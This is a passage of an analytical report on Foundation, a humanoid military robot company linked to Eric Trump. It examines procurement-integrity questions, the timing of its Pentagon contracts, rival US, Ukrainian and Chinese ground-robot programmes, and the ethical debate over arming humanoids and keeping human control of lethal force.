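| Procurement Integrity Act, 41 U.S.C. 2102 | Officials and, in part, outsiders | Someone knowingly leaked or obtained a rival's bid, or the government's private evaluation of bids, before the award |

Breaking the ethics rules on misuse of office and impartiality normally leads to discipline, not prison. The rules also fit this case awkwardly because they focus on an official's own relationships, and a contracting officer who has never met Eric Trump has no personal tie to declare. The impartiality rule does tell employees to seek advice about other circumstances that might raise doubts about their impartiality, but an official who is frightened of the White House may be the least likely to ask.

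The purchasing rules are a better fit because they have long required officials to treat bidders with complete impartiality, whatever the reason for a preference. To prove a breach, an investigator would need to see the contract file and find, for example, that a senior official had overruled the technical reviewers.

Eric Trump can legally ask the Pentagon to buy Foundation's robots. He would break the law by obtaining a rival's confidential bid or bribing an official, but no one has produced evidence that he did either. The Post found no evidence that either brother had used political connections improperly on behalf of a company.

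### Could he have influenced the existing contracts?

The most recent contract with a known date, the Navy's SquadBot award to IHMC, was signed on 21 August 2025, at least four months before Eric Trump invested. Foundation had inherited Boardwalk's contracts even earlier, when it bought the company.

The dates of two other IHMC contracts are unknown, so the test is incomplete. But by 26 February 2026, NBC Bay Area had found at least $18 million of contracts in federal data. Given the usual 90-day delay, the government probably signed those contracts in November 2025 or earlier. If NBC and TIME counted the same contracts, at most about $6 million of the $24 million could date from after Eric Trump's arrival.

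The company supplied Eric Trump's starting date, and he presumably talked to Foundation before he bought shares. But to influence the SquadBot award, he would have had to take an interest by the summer of 2025 and then sway a Navy research office that was running an open competition. There is perhaps a 95% chance that he played no part in that award.

Wilkins wrote in November that Foundation has a close relationship with federal procurement officials, which is hard to separate from Eric Trump's involvement. Wilkins did not name any officials or describe any meetings.

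### Future contracts

Influence over later decisions is much more plausible. The Navy had committed little of SquadBot's maximum value when Eric Trump joined Foundation, so any decision to release much more would have come during his time as adviser. A later increase would be weak evidence of favouritism, because the Navy wrote the options for it into the contract in 2025 and it would benefit IHMC first.

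A new award made directly to Foundation would deserve closer attention, because an agency might be able to make it without a competition, as SBIR Phase III work based on Boardwalk's research. The Deep Dive called this route "legally routine, but politically combustible". Without a competition, no reviewers score rival proposals and no losing company has a reason to complain, so there may be nobody outside the government who knows enough to object.

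Eric Trump might not have to ask for anything to influence a contract decision. The August letter quotes an expert who told the Post that an official could reasonably believe that acting against the family's financial interest "is a dangerous thing". An official who believes this might approve a mediocre proposal without receiving a call, and it would be very hard to prove why. But a competent official might approve the same proposal because the military wants humanoid robots and few American companies are offering to build them for war.

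Congress has considered stricter rules, but they would probably not apply to Foundation. One proposal for the 2027 defence bill would require a new code of conduct for the Office of Strategic Capital, a Pentagon unit that lends to and invests in companies, and for similar units. Another would stop that office from buying shares in companies in which the president's family holds a stake. Foundation's known funding comes from research contracts, which neither proposal covers.

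### The appearance of favour

Foundation has an appearance problem whether or not anyone has favoured it. Its adviser Eric Trump, the president's son, went on national television to promote the company alongside news of a Pentagon contract. Ethics experts told the Post that the Trump brothers should stay out of companies whose main business is seeking government contracts, because of the potential for abuse.

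The case against such a rule is that Eric Trump is a private citizen and that, for many companies in the brothers' portfolio, Pentagon sales are only part of the business. A ban would also be hard to define, since almost any large manufacturer might one day have a government customer. But he could remain an investor in Foundation without taking a title or promoting its military work. That would remove much of the appearance of favouritism and do the company little harm, unless it wanted him for his name.

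The appearance of a conflict of interest also affects people who did nothing wrong. If the $24 million figure comes from IHMC's Navy contract, Foundation's publicity exposed the research institute's ordinary award to an accusation of corruption.

### Other defence companies tied to the president's sons

Most of the larger awards involve Donald Trump Jr., who became a partner in the venture firm 1789 Capital in November 2024, days after his father's re-election. He shares in the firm's profits but does not sit on the committee that chooses its investments.

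| Company | Family link | Government award | Order of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | Eric Trump and American Ventures | Disputed $24 million | Awards with known dates came first |
| Powerus, drones | Both brothers | First Pentagon contract, announced in April 2026 | Investment announced in March 2026, before the contract |
| Vulcan Elements, rare-earth magnets | 1789 Capital | $620 million conditional loan | Investment and loan both in August 2025 |
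| PsiQuantum, quantum computing | 1789 Capital | $10.8 million, then $125 million | Investment came between the two |
| Firehawk Aerospace, rocket engines | 1789 Capital | $4.9 million | Investment came first, by seven months |
| Hadrian, automated factories | 1789 Capital | $900 million from the Navy | Investment came first |

Vulcan is the most serious case in the table. The Post reported that the Pentagon moved its loan application ahead of other companies', and ProPublica reported that a senior White House official, Peter Navarro, had intervened to help it. In June, Democrats wrote to the White House that this, if accurate, would show "a staggering level of corruption" (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). The allegation involves a named official and a specific decision, and the public case against Foundation includes neither.

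Events at Powerus resemble what critics thought had happened at Foundation. The brothers' backing became public in March, and the company announced its first Pentagon contract on 30 April. This timing is suspicious, but it can't show whether the investment caused the award. Investors look for companies that are about to win contracts, and some would have won them without the investment.

The total for all 15 companies was $3.2 billion, according to the Post. Excluding SpaceX and the weapons maker Anduril, the companies received more than three times as much government funding as they had before the president's second term. But the Pentagon was also putting more money into defence startups in general during this period, with support from both parties. A fair test would compare these companies with similar startups that have no link to the family.

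The totals also have some of the same problems as Foundation's $24 million. The August letter lists $2.1 billion for SpaceX, $1 billion for Anduril and $620 million for Vulcan's loan, which add up to $3.72 billion, more than the stated total for all 15 companies. The figures must use different counting rules, perhaps because some include money the government has promised only conditionally.

In May, Garcia gave a smaller total of "over $725 million" in loans, grants and awards. The awards he cited add up to about $727 million, and Vulcan's loan makes up 85% of that. Removing Foundation's doubtful $24 million contract lowers the sum only slightly, to about $703 million, and doesn't affect the questions about the other companies.

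Foundation has not been the main target of the follow-up. In May, Warren sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth written questions about several companies and any conversations he had with the family before his confirmation. *Following Armed Services Committee Hearing, Warren Questions Hegseth* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) mentions Powerus and four companies backed by 1789 Capital, but not Foundation.

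In November, Representative Jamie Raskin, the incoming chair of the House Judiciary Committee, demanded two years of communications with 1789 Capital from four more companies: Hadrian, the vape maker Juul, the prediction market Polymarket and the gun seller GrabAGun (Associated Press, 2026). As chair, he will be much better able to compel answers. A similar request to Foundation for its communications with Eric Trump and American Ventures would cover the months before Eric Trump invested, when the Navy signed the SquadBot contract, and any later attempt to use his name with the Pentagon.

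## The Pentagon's other humanoid and legged robot projects

A $24 million contract would be tiny for the Pentagon but large for a humanoid robot project. In 2026 most of the US military's new work on ground robots was on vehicles with wheels or tracks. Its best-publicised humanoid project was an Army contest with less than half a million dollars in prizes. The only complete robot among the winners came from IHMC, whose Navy contract is probably the source of Foundation's $24 million figure.

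### How large $24 million is

The Trump administration requested $1.5 trillion for defence in fiscal year 2027, according to Defense Daily. The reported $24 million contract equals about $1 of every $62,500 requested.

Ground robots are a more useful comparison. Nexithon Technologies' *Ground Robots Ran 112,000 Missions This Year* (2026) cites an estimate by the analysts Axis Intelligence that the US put $210 million into autonomous ground vehicles in fiscal 2026. That was 1.6% of the $13.4 billion for all autonomous systems. The other contract figures below come from Army announcements, Nexithon and The Next Web.

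| What the money covers | Amount | $24 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Whole defence request, fiscal 2027 | $1.5 trillion | 0.0016% |
| Anduril's ten-year Army contract | $20 billion | 0.12% |
| Autonomous systems of all kinds, fiscal 2026 | $13.4 billion | 0.18% |
| Autonomous ground vehicles, fiscal 2026 | $210 million | 11% |
| 624 equipment-carrying robots, ordered in 2019 | $162.4 million | 15% |
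| Self-driving systems for infantry trucks, three firms | $15.5 million | 155% |
| The Army's humanoid contest, prizes and follow-on contracts | $1.74 million | 1,379% |

The 11% figure overstates the contract's importance. The $24 million ceiling probably covers several years, while the $210 million for ground vehicles covers one, and research on humanoids may come out of a different part of the budget. The $1.26 million that the Navy had committed to IHMC's SquadBot contract equals 0.6% of the ground-vehicle money.

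Nexithon also reports that the Pentagon's list of major weapons programmes for fiscal 2027 includes no ground robot. It calls the equipment carriers from 2019 the only American ground robots in service, but US forces have also used tracked bomb-disposal robots for two decades. Nexithon is right, though, that the Pentagon has mostly paid for prototypes.

### The Army's contest for humanoids

The Army opened a contest called xTechHumanoid in August 2025 to find out how much commercial humanoids could already do. *xTechHumanoid competition militarizes humanoid technology for Soldiers* (Hepburn, 2025) sets out the rules. Companies and nonprofits of any size, American or foreign, could enter with a five-page paper and a short video. The Army would choose up to six complete robots and up to four subsystems, such as sensors or power supplies, and pay each finalist $25,000.

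The finalists would then demonstrate their technology to military experts. Up to two complete robots could win $75,000 each, and up to three subsystems could win $30,000 each, bringing the contest's maximum total prize money to $490,000. The Army could also give winners follow-on contracts from a shared pool of $1.25 million.

It received 103 papers and chose ten finalists. Nine of them gave demonstrations at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia, on 9 and 10 September 2026, according to 商傳媒. The Army named five winners the next day, as a Pentagon release carried by Targeted News Service shows. InternetUA listed what each had built:

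- IHMC: a complete humanoid with impact-resistant joints, ballistic protection and a mixture of AI and human control.
- ACEs Group: a power system that stores energy for humanoids.
- Hydroplane: light, portable generators for places that are hard to resupply.
- RAS Labs: fingertip sensors that detect pressure, an object's shape and whether it is slipping.
- Velocity Explorations: software that turns a commander's intent into actions for a robot.

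Only one complete robot won, although the rules allowed two. The judges may have found only one good enough, or few complete robots may have reached the final. Two of the five winners supply power, and the military group that ran the contest with the Army plans to work on power and energy limits next.

The winning robot is Alex. ETNews's *장병 대신 위험 임무…美 육군 '로봇 병사' 시험* (2026), a South Korean report, lists it at 179 centimetres tall and 85 kilograms (about 187 pounds). It can move at 1.5 metres a second or more, operate for over two hours on its battery and continuously handle loads of at least 15 kilograms (33 pounds). TechSpot's *US Army backs humanoid robot with ballistic protection for future battlefield missions* (2026) adds that it has 29 joints. By its published specifications, Alex is slightly slower than the Phantom MK-1 and handles a smaller load, but it has performed in front of military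 judges.

The two robots are also related because Foundation bought an IHMC spin-out for part of its core technology, according to the BBC article that Hiru News republished. IHMC's own military projects focus on non-combat uses.

Hepburn wrote that contest entrants must not already be under contract to the government for "related work", yet IHMC signed the SquadBot contract two weeks after entries opened. The Army presumably read the rule narrowly. If so, Boardwalk's old research contracts probably would not have kept Foundation out either. Foundation is not among the winners, and it may never have entered.

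The contest was closer to market research than to buying. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, called the xTech programme "our method of surveying the industry landscape", TechSpot reported. AviationPros' *U.S. Army xTech Humanoid Competition Announces Hydroplane as Finalist* (2026) mentioned a possible SBIR contract for winners, but IHMC could not take one because it is a nonprofit. *Army Seeks Novel Autonomous Ground and Launched Effects Solutions* (Kent, 2025) announced another Army contest, for ground robots and small launched drones that were ready to deploy, with a $2 million prize pool, four times as large as the humanoid contest's.

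Some of this work is at an early stage. Aptima, a Massachusetts engineering firm that was a finalist but did not win, is developing software that lets a humanoid recover from a slip or free a trapped foot without human help. Most walking robots choose from preset gaits, which can fail when the ground changes unexpectedly. Aptima instead runs thousands of simulated robots at once and rewards the movements that work, giving the software months of practice in about a day.

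Aptima engineer Jordan Coker put the system at level three or four on the government's nine-level technology readiness scale, according to *Army xTechHumanoid Competition Highlights Aptima's Fully Autonomous Robot Mobility Research* (2026). Those levels cover laboratory work. In October, Terrill described the field in Army Times as "still a long way off from mass-producing Terminators" (*US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots*, 2026).

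### Scout AI and self-driving trucks

In April, Semafor mentioned Scout AI alongside Foundation as another startup trying to build robot armies with the Pentagon. Scout AI makes software, so the comparison is a little misleading. Its main product, Fury, is an AI model that turns camera images and plain-language orders into commands for an unmanned vehicle. The company wants the same model to control many kinds of machine.

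Its best-documented military contract dates from August 2025, when the Army hired Scout AI, Forterra and Overland AI to fit their software to the Infantry Support Vehicle, a light truck that carries nine soldiers. *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy* (John, 2025) gave the combined value as about $15.5 million, or a little over $5 million per firm if split equally. The 16-month contracts required prototypes for soldiers to try in May 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Forterra, Overland AI, Scout AI Nab Army Contracts For Autonomous Ground Vehicles*.

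Colby Adcock, who runs Scout AI, expects humanoid soldiers within a few years. But the Army hired his company to automate a vehicle it already owned, which it could do without putting a robot in the driver's seat to turn the wheel.

### Infantry Last Tactical Mile

The Army's Infantry Last Tactical Mile programme covers bringing supplies to soldiers at the front and bringing wounded soldiers back, the two support jobs that Foundation most often proposes for Phantom. The "last tactical mile" is the dangerous stretch between support units and the forward line.

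On 11 August 2026 the Army chose six companies for its last tactical mile program: Maren-Go, Overland AI, Forterra, Hendrick's Motorsports, American Rheinmetall and HDT. Each will deliver four prototypes, for a total of 24, according to Breaking Defense's *Army awards 6 companies prototype contracts for last tactical mile program* (2026). The machines must be able to drive out of their operators' sight.

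The designs the companies have disclosed are vehicles. American Rheinmetall is offering a version of its Mission Master, which the Marines already use, and Overland AI has fitted its software to an off-road buggy made by Polaris. Forterra declined to name its entry, but in April it had shown a vehicle for the same jobs, built on a Polaris utility truck.

After a series of demonstrations, an Army unit will use the machines in an operational assessment in early 2027. The results will inform a decision about production, according to John (2026) in *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations*. The Army did not announce the value of the awards, which are "other transaction" agreements.

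Foundation therefore faces competition from six companies whose machines soldiers will test in the same year that Foundation hopes to scale up. The Army could also buy humanoids, but they would have to do something that a successful vehicle could not.

The Army's breaching programme also uses vehicles. In July it picked Caterpillar, Forterra, IDV USA and Overland AI to find ways through obstacles and minefields, according to Breaking Defense's *Army selects four companies for new autonomous breaching program* (2026). That work and putting an explosive on a door are both called breaching, but they are different jobs, so the programme does not compete with Phantom.

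Defence Blog's *U.S. Army selects Swarmbotics AI for autonomous robot swarms* reported that the Army had also hired Swarmbotics AI to develop, alongside the 1st Cavalry Division, small ground robots that work in groups. The robots are meant to be cheap enough that the Army can afford to lose them.

### Robot dogs

The US military has used quadrupeds more than any other type of legged robot. Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida and an Air National Guard unit in Portland have tried them as guards. The robot walks a patrol route with cameras and other sensors, and a person monitors what it detects. It can cover wet or broken ground that would stop a patrol car, and it doesn't lose focus from boredom as a human guard might. Semafor reported in April that the military was also testing quadrupeds for reconnaissance.

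Four legs make both jobs easier. A quadruped moving slowly can keep three feet on the ground, forming a stable triangle under its weight. It is also low, so a fall does less damage. A humanoid has to balance on one foot at every step, with most of its weight several feet above the ground.

In Saudi Arabia, the Army tested at least one quadruped robot armed with a rifle that uses AI to help it aim. Fankhauser, of Robozaps, told the BBC that armed quadrupeds had not yet appeared much in active warfare.

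Unitree, a Chinese competitor, based its most successful robot dogs on innovations that US military money had supported, according to *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs*, a Reuters investigation (Martina, 2026). The Pentagon put Unitree on its list of Chinese military companies in February 2026, The Next Web reported. Paying for early research on humanoids likewise does not guarantee that an American company will be the one to make them cheaply.

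### What Ukraine's ground robots do

Ukraine provides much better evidence about ground robots than any contest. According to defence ministry figures reported by Nexithon, its forces used them for 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, or about 811 a day. *Ukraine’s former defense minister launches ‘Manhattan Project’ for killer robots* (Livingstone, 2026), a Defense News article, also cites the ministry and gives a matching count of more than 25,000 missions in August, 3.3 times the January level.

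The ministry collects the counts through DELTA, the software Ukrainian units use to manage the battle. Units earn points for missions with ground robots and can exchange those points for drones and other equipment, so part of the rise may come from more careful logging. But purchases suggest that most of the rise is real. Ukraine's procurement agency has contracted for more than 22,000 ground robots since January, nearly twice as many as in all of 2025.

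These robots mostly carry ammunition, food and water, and bring back the wounded. In the units that use them most, about 19 of every 20 tasks are logistics or evacuation, according to *Ground Robots Are a Logistics Revolution First and a Combat One Second* (Farr, 2026), which draws on *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026). Demand for deliveries has grown because soldiers who scatter and dig in to escape drones need more equipment.

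This supports half of Foundation's argument. LeBlanc was right that soldiers need a machine to fetch supplies under fire, and armies will clearly use one if it works. But Ukraine is meeting that need with thousands of vehicles, which a person usually steers over a Starlink satellite link.

*Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots* (Griessel, 2026) reported that Ukraine might receive 50,000 ground robots this year, but that the many manufacturers follow no common standard, which makes the machines hard to operate in large numbers. Adding a humanoid with its own spare parts and controls would make this worse.

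Some of the vehicles are American. Forterra delivered 105 of its Lancers to Ukraine in under six months, and Nexithon reports that they have completed more than 1,400 supply missions and 88 evacuations. That is only about 14 missions per vehicle, but no American humanoid has a comparable record. Croxton (2026) reported in *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots* that the Pentagon has started to follow Ukraine's example, although many of its robots are more complicated than the expendable ones Ukraine buys.

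### Legs against wheels and tracks

The case for humanoids is that soldiers fight in places built for people. Stairs, doors, ladders, vehicle seats, rifles and screwdrivers all fit the human body. Pathak told the BBC that a humanoid can use all of these without anyone reinventing them. An army could then use one robot for many jobs.

Coker made the less familiar argument that a humanoid entering a place first will meet many of the obstacles a person would, so the soldiers behind it can learn from its difficulties what to expect. This is true, but a small drone with a camera can show them most of the same obstacles.

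Łysoń (2026), in *Przyszłość wojny właśnie dostała nogi. Armia USA wybrała robota-żołnierza do najgorszych misji*, gives the usual objections to legged military robots: wheels are simpler than legs, tracks are tougher, flying drones don't have to climb stairs, and an army can mount a weapon on a much less complicated machine. Scott Patterson, the former Marine, made the last point about Foundation's mortar video, saying that an automatic turret would do the job. A turret holds the tube and the ammunition in fixed positions, so it doesn't have to find a shell, grip it or line it up visually.

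Machines with other shapes can also do several of the things a humanoid is meant to do. Quadrupeds and some tracked robots can climb stairs, and either can open a door if it has an arm. Scout AI's contract shows that a truck can drive itself without a robot at the wheel. The main remaining advantage of a human shape is the combination of two good hands, a person's reach and a body narrow enough for a corridor, and today's robot hands are the weakest part of that combination.

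Cost is harder to judge because the Phantom MK-1 is cheaper to buy than the Army's equipment carrier but costs more per pound of load. The Next Web puts the MK-1's price at about $150,000, while the Army's 2019 order works out at about $260,000 per carrier. The carrier was designed to haul 1,000 pounds, so it costs about $260 per pound of load, against $3,400 for the MK-1. To match the carrier, the MK-2 would have to cost about $46,000 if it can carry the 175 pounds that The Next Web reported in April, or about $52,000 if it can carry the 198 pounds announced in November. Pathak's long-term goal is under $20,000. A humanoid at that price would cost less per pound of load than the Army's carrier, though probably not less than the simpler vehicles that Ukraine uses.

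Falls and battery life are more basic problems. A humanoid collapses if it loses power, while a wheeled robot simply stops. Legs also use energy to keep the robot standing. At 1.5 metres a second, Alex could walk 10.8 kilometres on two hours of battery, so it could deliver its 33-pound load to someone about 5 kilometres away and return with little charge left.

The better choice depends on the task:

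| Task | Best machine today | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying supplies over open ground | Wheels or tracks | Much larger loads and no risk of losing its balance |
| Evacuating the wounded | Wheels or tracks | The casualty can lie flat, and weighs several times what Alex is rated to handle |
| Guarding a base | Quadruped, or wheels on paved ground | Needs cameras and steady walking, but no hands |
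| Scouting a building | Small drone or quadruped | Faster on stairs, and cheaper to lose |
| Loading and firing a mortar | Automatic turret | Repeats one movement with the same weapon |
| Driving a truck | Self-driving system | Controls the vehicle directly |
| Putting a charge on a door | Tracked robot with an arm | A humanoid might do better up a narrow staircase |
| Varied work with human tools indoors | A humanoid, once its hands are good enough | No single job is common enough to justify a special machine |

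The last row gives supporters of humanoids their best argument. In a ship's engine room or a contaminated laboratory, a robot might have to climb a ladder, open a locker, close a valve and carry out a sample. Designing a separate machine for each step would be impractical. Coker mentioned work around chemical, biological and nuclear hazards as a possible use, and the Army's contest rewarded the sensitive fingertips that such work needs.

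Wheeled and tracked robots are, for now, the better choice for most of the jobs Foundation has proposed near the front. Searching a building comes closest to an exception, because the robot may have to move furniture, open cupboards and deal with whatever is inside. But Pathak himself puts that job five to ten years away.

### Fedorov's six-month goal

Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, wants to move much faster. On 26 September he told a technology conference in Lviv that Ukraine needed a "new Manhattan Project" for robots. He then told Livingstone that he wanted a first confirmed battlefield result from a "humanoid-like" robot within six months, or by late March 2027.

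Fedorov said this left no time for research, so he would first invest in companies whose weapons had already been tested. His group would find a problem at the front, pay a team to solve it, test the product with troops and expand whatever worked. He used the same method from 2022 for his Army of Drones, which helped create Ukraine's first drone strike units, so his forecast deserves more attention than most.

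But cheap commercial drones could already fly when he started that programme. Livingstone reported that most of the designs in his presentation, including the humanoids, were not yet in combat use in Ukraine. "Humanoid-like" might also cover a wheeled robot with two arms. There is perhaps a one in three chance that a two-legged robot will do something useful at the front by the deadline, and less than a one in ten chance that any unit will be using such robots routinely.

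### China's military humanoids

Pathak and Eric Trump both present Foundation as part of a race with China. China is well ahead in commercial humanoids, and its manufacturers made about 95% of those shipped worldwide in 2025, according to a Bank of America estimate in Arise's *China eyes humanoid robots for battlefield combat as military research accelerates*. In August 2026 a Chinese humanoid, Tiangong Ultra, ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's world record. Its average speed was nearly seven times the Phantom MK-1's published walking speed.

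Two days after those games ended, the official newspaper of the Chinese military urged researchers to move humanoids from the laboratory to training grounds and called the robots "combatants". Walia (2026), a robotics researcher, cites such performances in *China is exploring humanoid robots for war* to argue that the mechanical problems of humanoids are "largely solved". That conclusion goes too far, because a sprint on a flat track is good evidence about motors and balance, but it lasts under nine seconds and doesn't test battery life or the hands.

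In September, Reuters published the most thorough investigation of China's military plans, based on more than 100 procurement notices, studies, patents and other documents. Reuters found no evidence that an operational Chinese unit had received an armed humanoid, Baptista reported, and it described the robots as unreliable outside controlled demonstrations.

The documents do show serious research. Humanoid.guide's *China accelerates research into military humanoid robots* summarises several of them:

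- In May 2025 the military sought to buy a humanoid, with installation and training.
- In August 2025 researchers at its National University of Defense Technology modelled an urban assault with six robots, which could include humanoids, quadrupeds and vehicles. Split between two teams, they would help troops to clear a building room by room.
- In September 2025 a notice linked to the same university requested a system for humanoid perception and handling of objects.
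- In June 2026 the military budgeted about $300,000 to collect and label training data for humanoids, including data on what ground they can cross.

Reuters could not determine whether anyone had filled either of the 2025 orders. The Star's *From dance floor to war* (2026), a copy of the investigation, also mentions a scenario in which robots infiltrate enemy lines. These are plans and models, much like the roles Pathak describes in interviews.

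China has demonstrated at least one military humanoid in public. NextGen Defense reported that a robot at an event for army cadets in Nanjing copied the movements of a person wearing motion sensors. This is a form of teleoperation, which the Phantom MK-1 also supports.

Videos are much worse evidence. Clips that supposedly showed a Chinese army of humanoids spread widely online, but France 24 found that they were AI-generated fakes, according to The Next Web. In December 2025 the Chinese military's Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan, released its own AI-generated video of humanoids, the Greek newspaper To Vima reported.

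Fankhauser told the BBC that it was "fanciful" to think China could fight effectively with humanoids if a war over Taiwan began today. China's manufacturing lead could matter a lot once the robots are good enough to use, because it could then mass-produce them sooner than anyone else. For now, known military spending on these robots is small on both sides. The one Chinese budget that Reuters found is about a quarter of what the US Navy had committed to SquadBot by November 2025, although China publishes only part of its military spending.

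## The dispute over arming humanoid robots

Foundation promises that a person will approve any use of lethal force by its robots, but in two interviews Pathak described situations in which a robot could fire without approval. Pentagon policy allows such a robot if senior officials approve the robot first, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive that requirement.

The company's case for armed humanoids is strongest when a robot would replace a soldier in a fight that would happen anyway. Its case that armed robots would prevent wars is much weaker.

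### The company's case

LeBlanc's moral argument is mainly about soldiers. If a robot goes through a defended door first, the defenders can destroy only a machine.

Pathak extends the argument to civilians. In the BBC interview that Hiru News republished, he said that ground robots can be more precise than autonomous airstrikes. He also draws on the first law of robotics by Isaac Asimov, the science fiction writer to whom the company's name alludes. The law forbids a robot to harm a human or, by doing nothing, to let a human come to harm. Duncan (2026) reports in the Washington Post article *Killer robots are on the horizon* that Pathak focuses on the second half of the law because he expects armed robots to protect people.

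Pathak also thinks American restraint would be one-sided. "China doesn't share that. Russia doesn't share it," he told Duncan, referring to the refusal to arm robots. If rivals build armed robots anyway, American soldiers may have to face them without armed robots of their own.

Finally, Pathak argues that a large robot force would deter war. He imagines hundreds of thousands of AI-driven humanoids fighting on the ground, as drones already do in the air. Presumably an enemy could no longer hope to win by killing so many soldiers that the public gives up, and so would have less reason to attack.

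### Risk to soldiers and civilians

Shannon French, a former US military ethicist who teaches at Case Western Reserve University, objects to killing people without accepting any risk. Responding to a proposed sale of Phantoms to Israel, she told WIRED that sending robots means "we are not prepared to put any skin in the game" (Wilkins, 2026, *Eric Trump’s Company Moves to Send 1,000 Humanoid Combat Robots to Gaza*). Her objection is partly about respect for the people on the other side, but it also points to a practical danger, since a commander with no soldiers at risk has less reason to look for an alternative to shooting.

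French's objection is strongest for raids and occupations, and it hardly applies to a robot that carries water to a trench. Searching houses and running checkpoints put soldiers among civilians, and the fear of losing soldiers is one of the things that limits how often an army does these jobs. One reply to French is that armies already kill from safety, with cruise missiles and with drones whose pilots may sit on another continent, but those weapons cannot do either job.

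A better reply is that a robot can wait before shooting. Soldiers sometimes shoot unarmed people because hesitating could get them killed. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that a machine with no need to protect itself could hold its fire until the threat was certain. This is an advantage only if the army orders its robots to wait. Pathak's exceptions to human approval, however, are for situations in which the robot has to act fast.

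The robot would also have to recognise who is a fighter. An AI system that soldiers can fool with cardboard boxes, as Griffin described, may also mistake a civilian for a soldier. Even a fairly accurate robot would do badly where most people are civilians. If a robot searched a block of flats holding 100 people, five of them fighters, and correctly classified 95% of the fighters and 95% of the civilians, it would label about ten people as fighters, and half of them would be civilians.

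Human soldiers make such mistakes too, and the US government has argued since 2018 that automated targeting can reduce civilian casualties. That may be true of a missile aimed at a tank, but a robot in a building would have to tell whether someone is surrendering, wounded or reaching for a phone. Ryan Gariepy, who cofounded the Canadian company Clearpath Robotics, told Duncan that AI systems "fail in unexpected ways". Anthropic refused this year to let the Pentagon use its AI model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons, saying Claude was not yet reliable enough for life-and-death decisions. Phantom's software reportedly relies on the same general kind of model. Such models are improving quickly, but nobody has published an error rate for a humanoid robot telling fighters from civilians.

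Whether Pathak is right about precision depends on what the robot replaces. If the alternative is bombing a building, sending in a robot would probably save civilians, even if it makes some mistakes. If the alternative is sending in a trained team of soldiers, the robot could easily kill more civilians. And if the army would otherwise have left the building alone, any deaths the robot causes are additional.

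Nicole van Rooijen, director of the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, told the BBC that the human shape is "extra worrying". As people get used to humanoids in civilian life, they may trust one that is dangerous. This risk is greater when a robot's purpose is unclear, because people are unlikely to trust a faceless robot carrying a rifle. If the same model is used to carry both food and guns, civilians cannot tell which robots to run from, and enemy troops have good reason to shoot at every robot of that model.

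### Responsibility for a wrongful killing

Van Rooijen argues that armed robots blur accountability for killings. A court can try a soldier who murders a civilian, but when a robot kills the wrong person, those responsible could include the commander who sent it, the operator who supervised it and the company that trained it.

Michael Horowitz, a defence official in the Biden administration, told Duncan that "human responsibility never goes away", at least under Pentagon policy. The last point at which a person is responsible moves earlier, to when a commander decides to use the weapon after getting legal clearance.

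Horowitz is right that somebody remains in charge, but punishing that person fairly is difficult. A commander who knowingly sends an unreliable robot into a crowded building deserves blame, but one who sends a robot that passed its tests may have done nothing wrong if it harms someone by behaving in a way nobody predicted. A similar problem arises when an ordinary missile malfunctions, but it would arise more often with a robot that makes many separate decisions in a single mission.

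Good records of what the cameras captured, what the software inferred and what the operator approved would give an investigator a much better chance of finding out whether a person was negligent.

### Rivals and deterrence

Pathak's claim about rivals is better supported for drones than for humanoids. *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes Russia as the closest to having a drone that can find and strike targets entirely on its own. But Reuters found no operational Chinese unit with an armed humanoid. This evidence is a good reason for the United States to study armed humanoids and ways to defeat them, but it doesn't show that American troops need their own, because a cheap drone or an automatic turret might counter an enemy humanoid better.

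Van Rooijen proposes international rules as the answer to an arms race. Rules could help if each side would prefer that neither had the weapons, but each would need a way to check that the other was complying. Checking this is hard with humanoids because an armed robot may differ from an unarmed one only in its software and what it is holding.

She also argues that autonomous weapons lower the barrier to war, which directly challenges Pathak's argument about deterrence. A robot force discourages attacks on its owner, but it also makes it easier for its owner to attack, because fewer families will lose someone and fewer voters will object. Which effect is larger depends on who owns the robots and what they want. A small country that fears invasion might be safer with them, but if a large country with territorial ambitions had them, its neighbours might be less safe.

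Armed drones are the nearest precedent. The United States carried out hundreds of drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen, where it was very unlikely to send an army. Some of those strikes probably replaced riskier raids or heavier bombing, but others probably would not have happened if they had put American pilots in danger. This suggests that weapons that put fewer of a country's own troops at risk lead to more frequent small uses of force. The drone record is weak evidence about large wars, which leaders also avoid because of the economic damage and the danger of nuclear escalation.

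Deterrence is the weakest part of Pathak's case because it requires a force that an enemy believes would win, and the MK-1 is far from being one.

### The promise of human control

Foundation's position has loosened as interviewers have asked more about it. In autumn 2025 NewsNation reported that the robots would not be fully autonomous, but in the same report Pathak predicted fully autonomous warfare on land, at sea and in the air. In April 2026 The Next Web reported that operators keep final authority over lethal decisions.

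Reports that a robot might skip human confirmation are based on Pathak's own statements. In June he told the BBC that humans should be "in the loop", approving lethal force before the robot acts. But he said a robot might need to fire autonomously to avoid a catastrophe and, in the BBC's paraphrase, saw other scenarios in which human authorisation was "less critical". Duncan reported in August that Pathak wants to taper human involvement when speed is essential, for example when a robot could save lives but has less than a minute to act.

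Both accounts paraphrase him, so his exact conditions are unclear. But they come from separate interviews and agree, so a misunderstanding is unlikely. Neither describes a feature that Foundation has built or a rule that the Pentagon has accepted.

Unless Foundation defines the exception much more tightly, it could cover most of the fighting the robot would do. The main combat role Pathak sees for Phantom is searching buildings, where almost every decision to shoot takes less than a minute and could save somebody's life.

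The company also wants to reduce teleoperation, which The Next Web considers to be in tension with human control. The two aims are compatible in principle. A robot can walk, climb stairs and open doors by itself and still have to ask before it fires. In practice there are two problems:

- **Jamming.** A robot that has lost its radio link cannot ask for permission, so it must either hold its fire or decide alone.
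- **Workload.** An operator who no longer steers can supervise more robots. With 20 robots that each request permission every two minutes, the operator has six seconds for each decision. That is enough time to press a button, but rarely enough to check who is in the picture.

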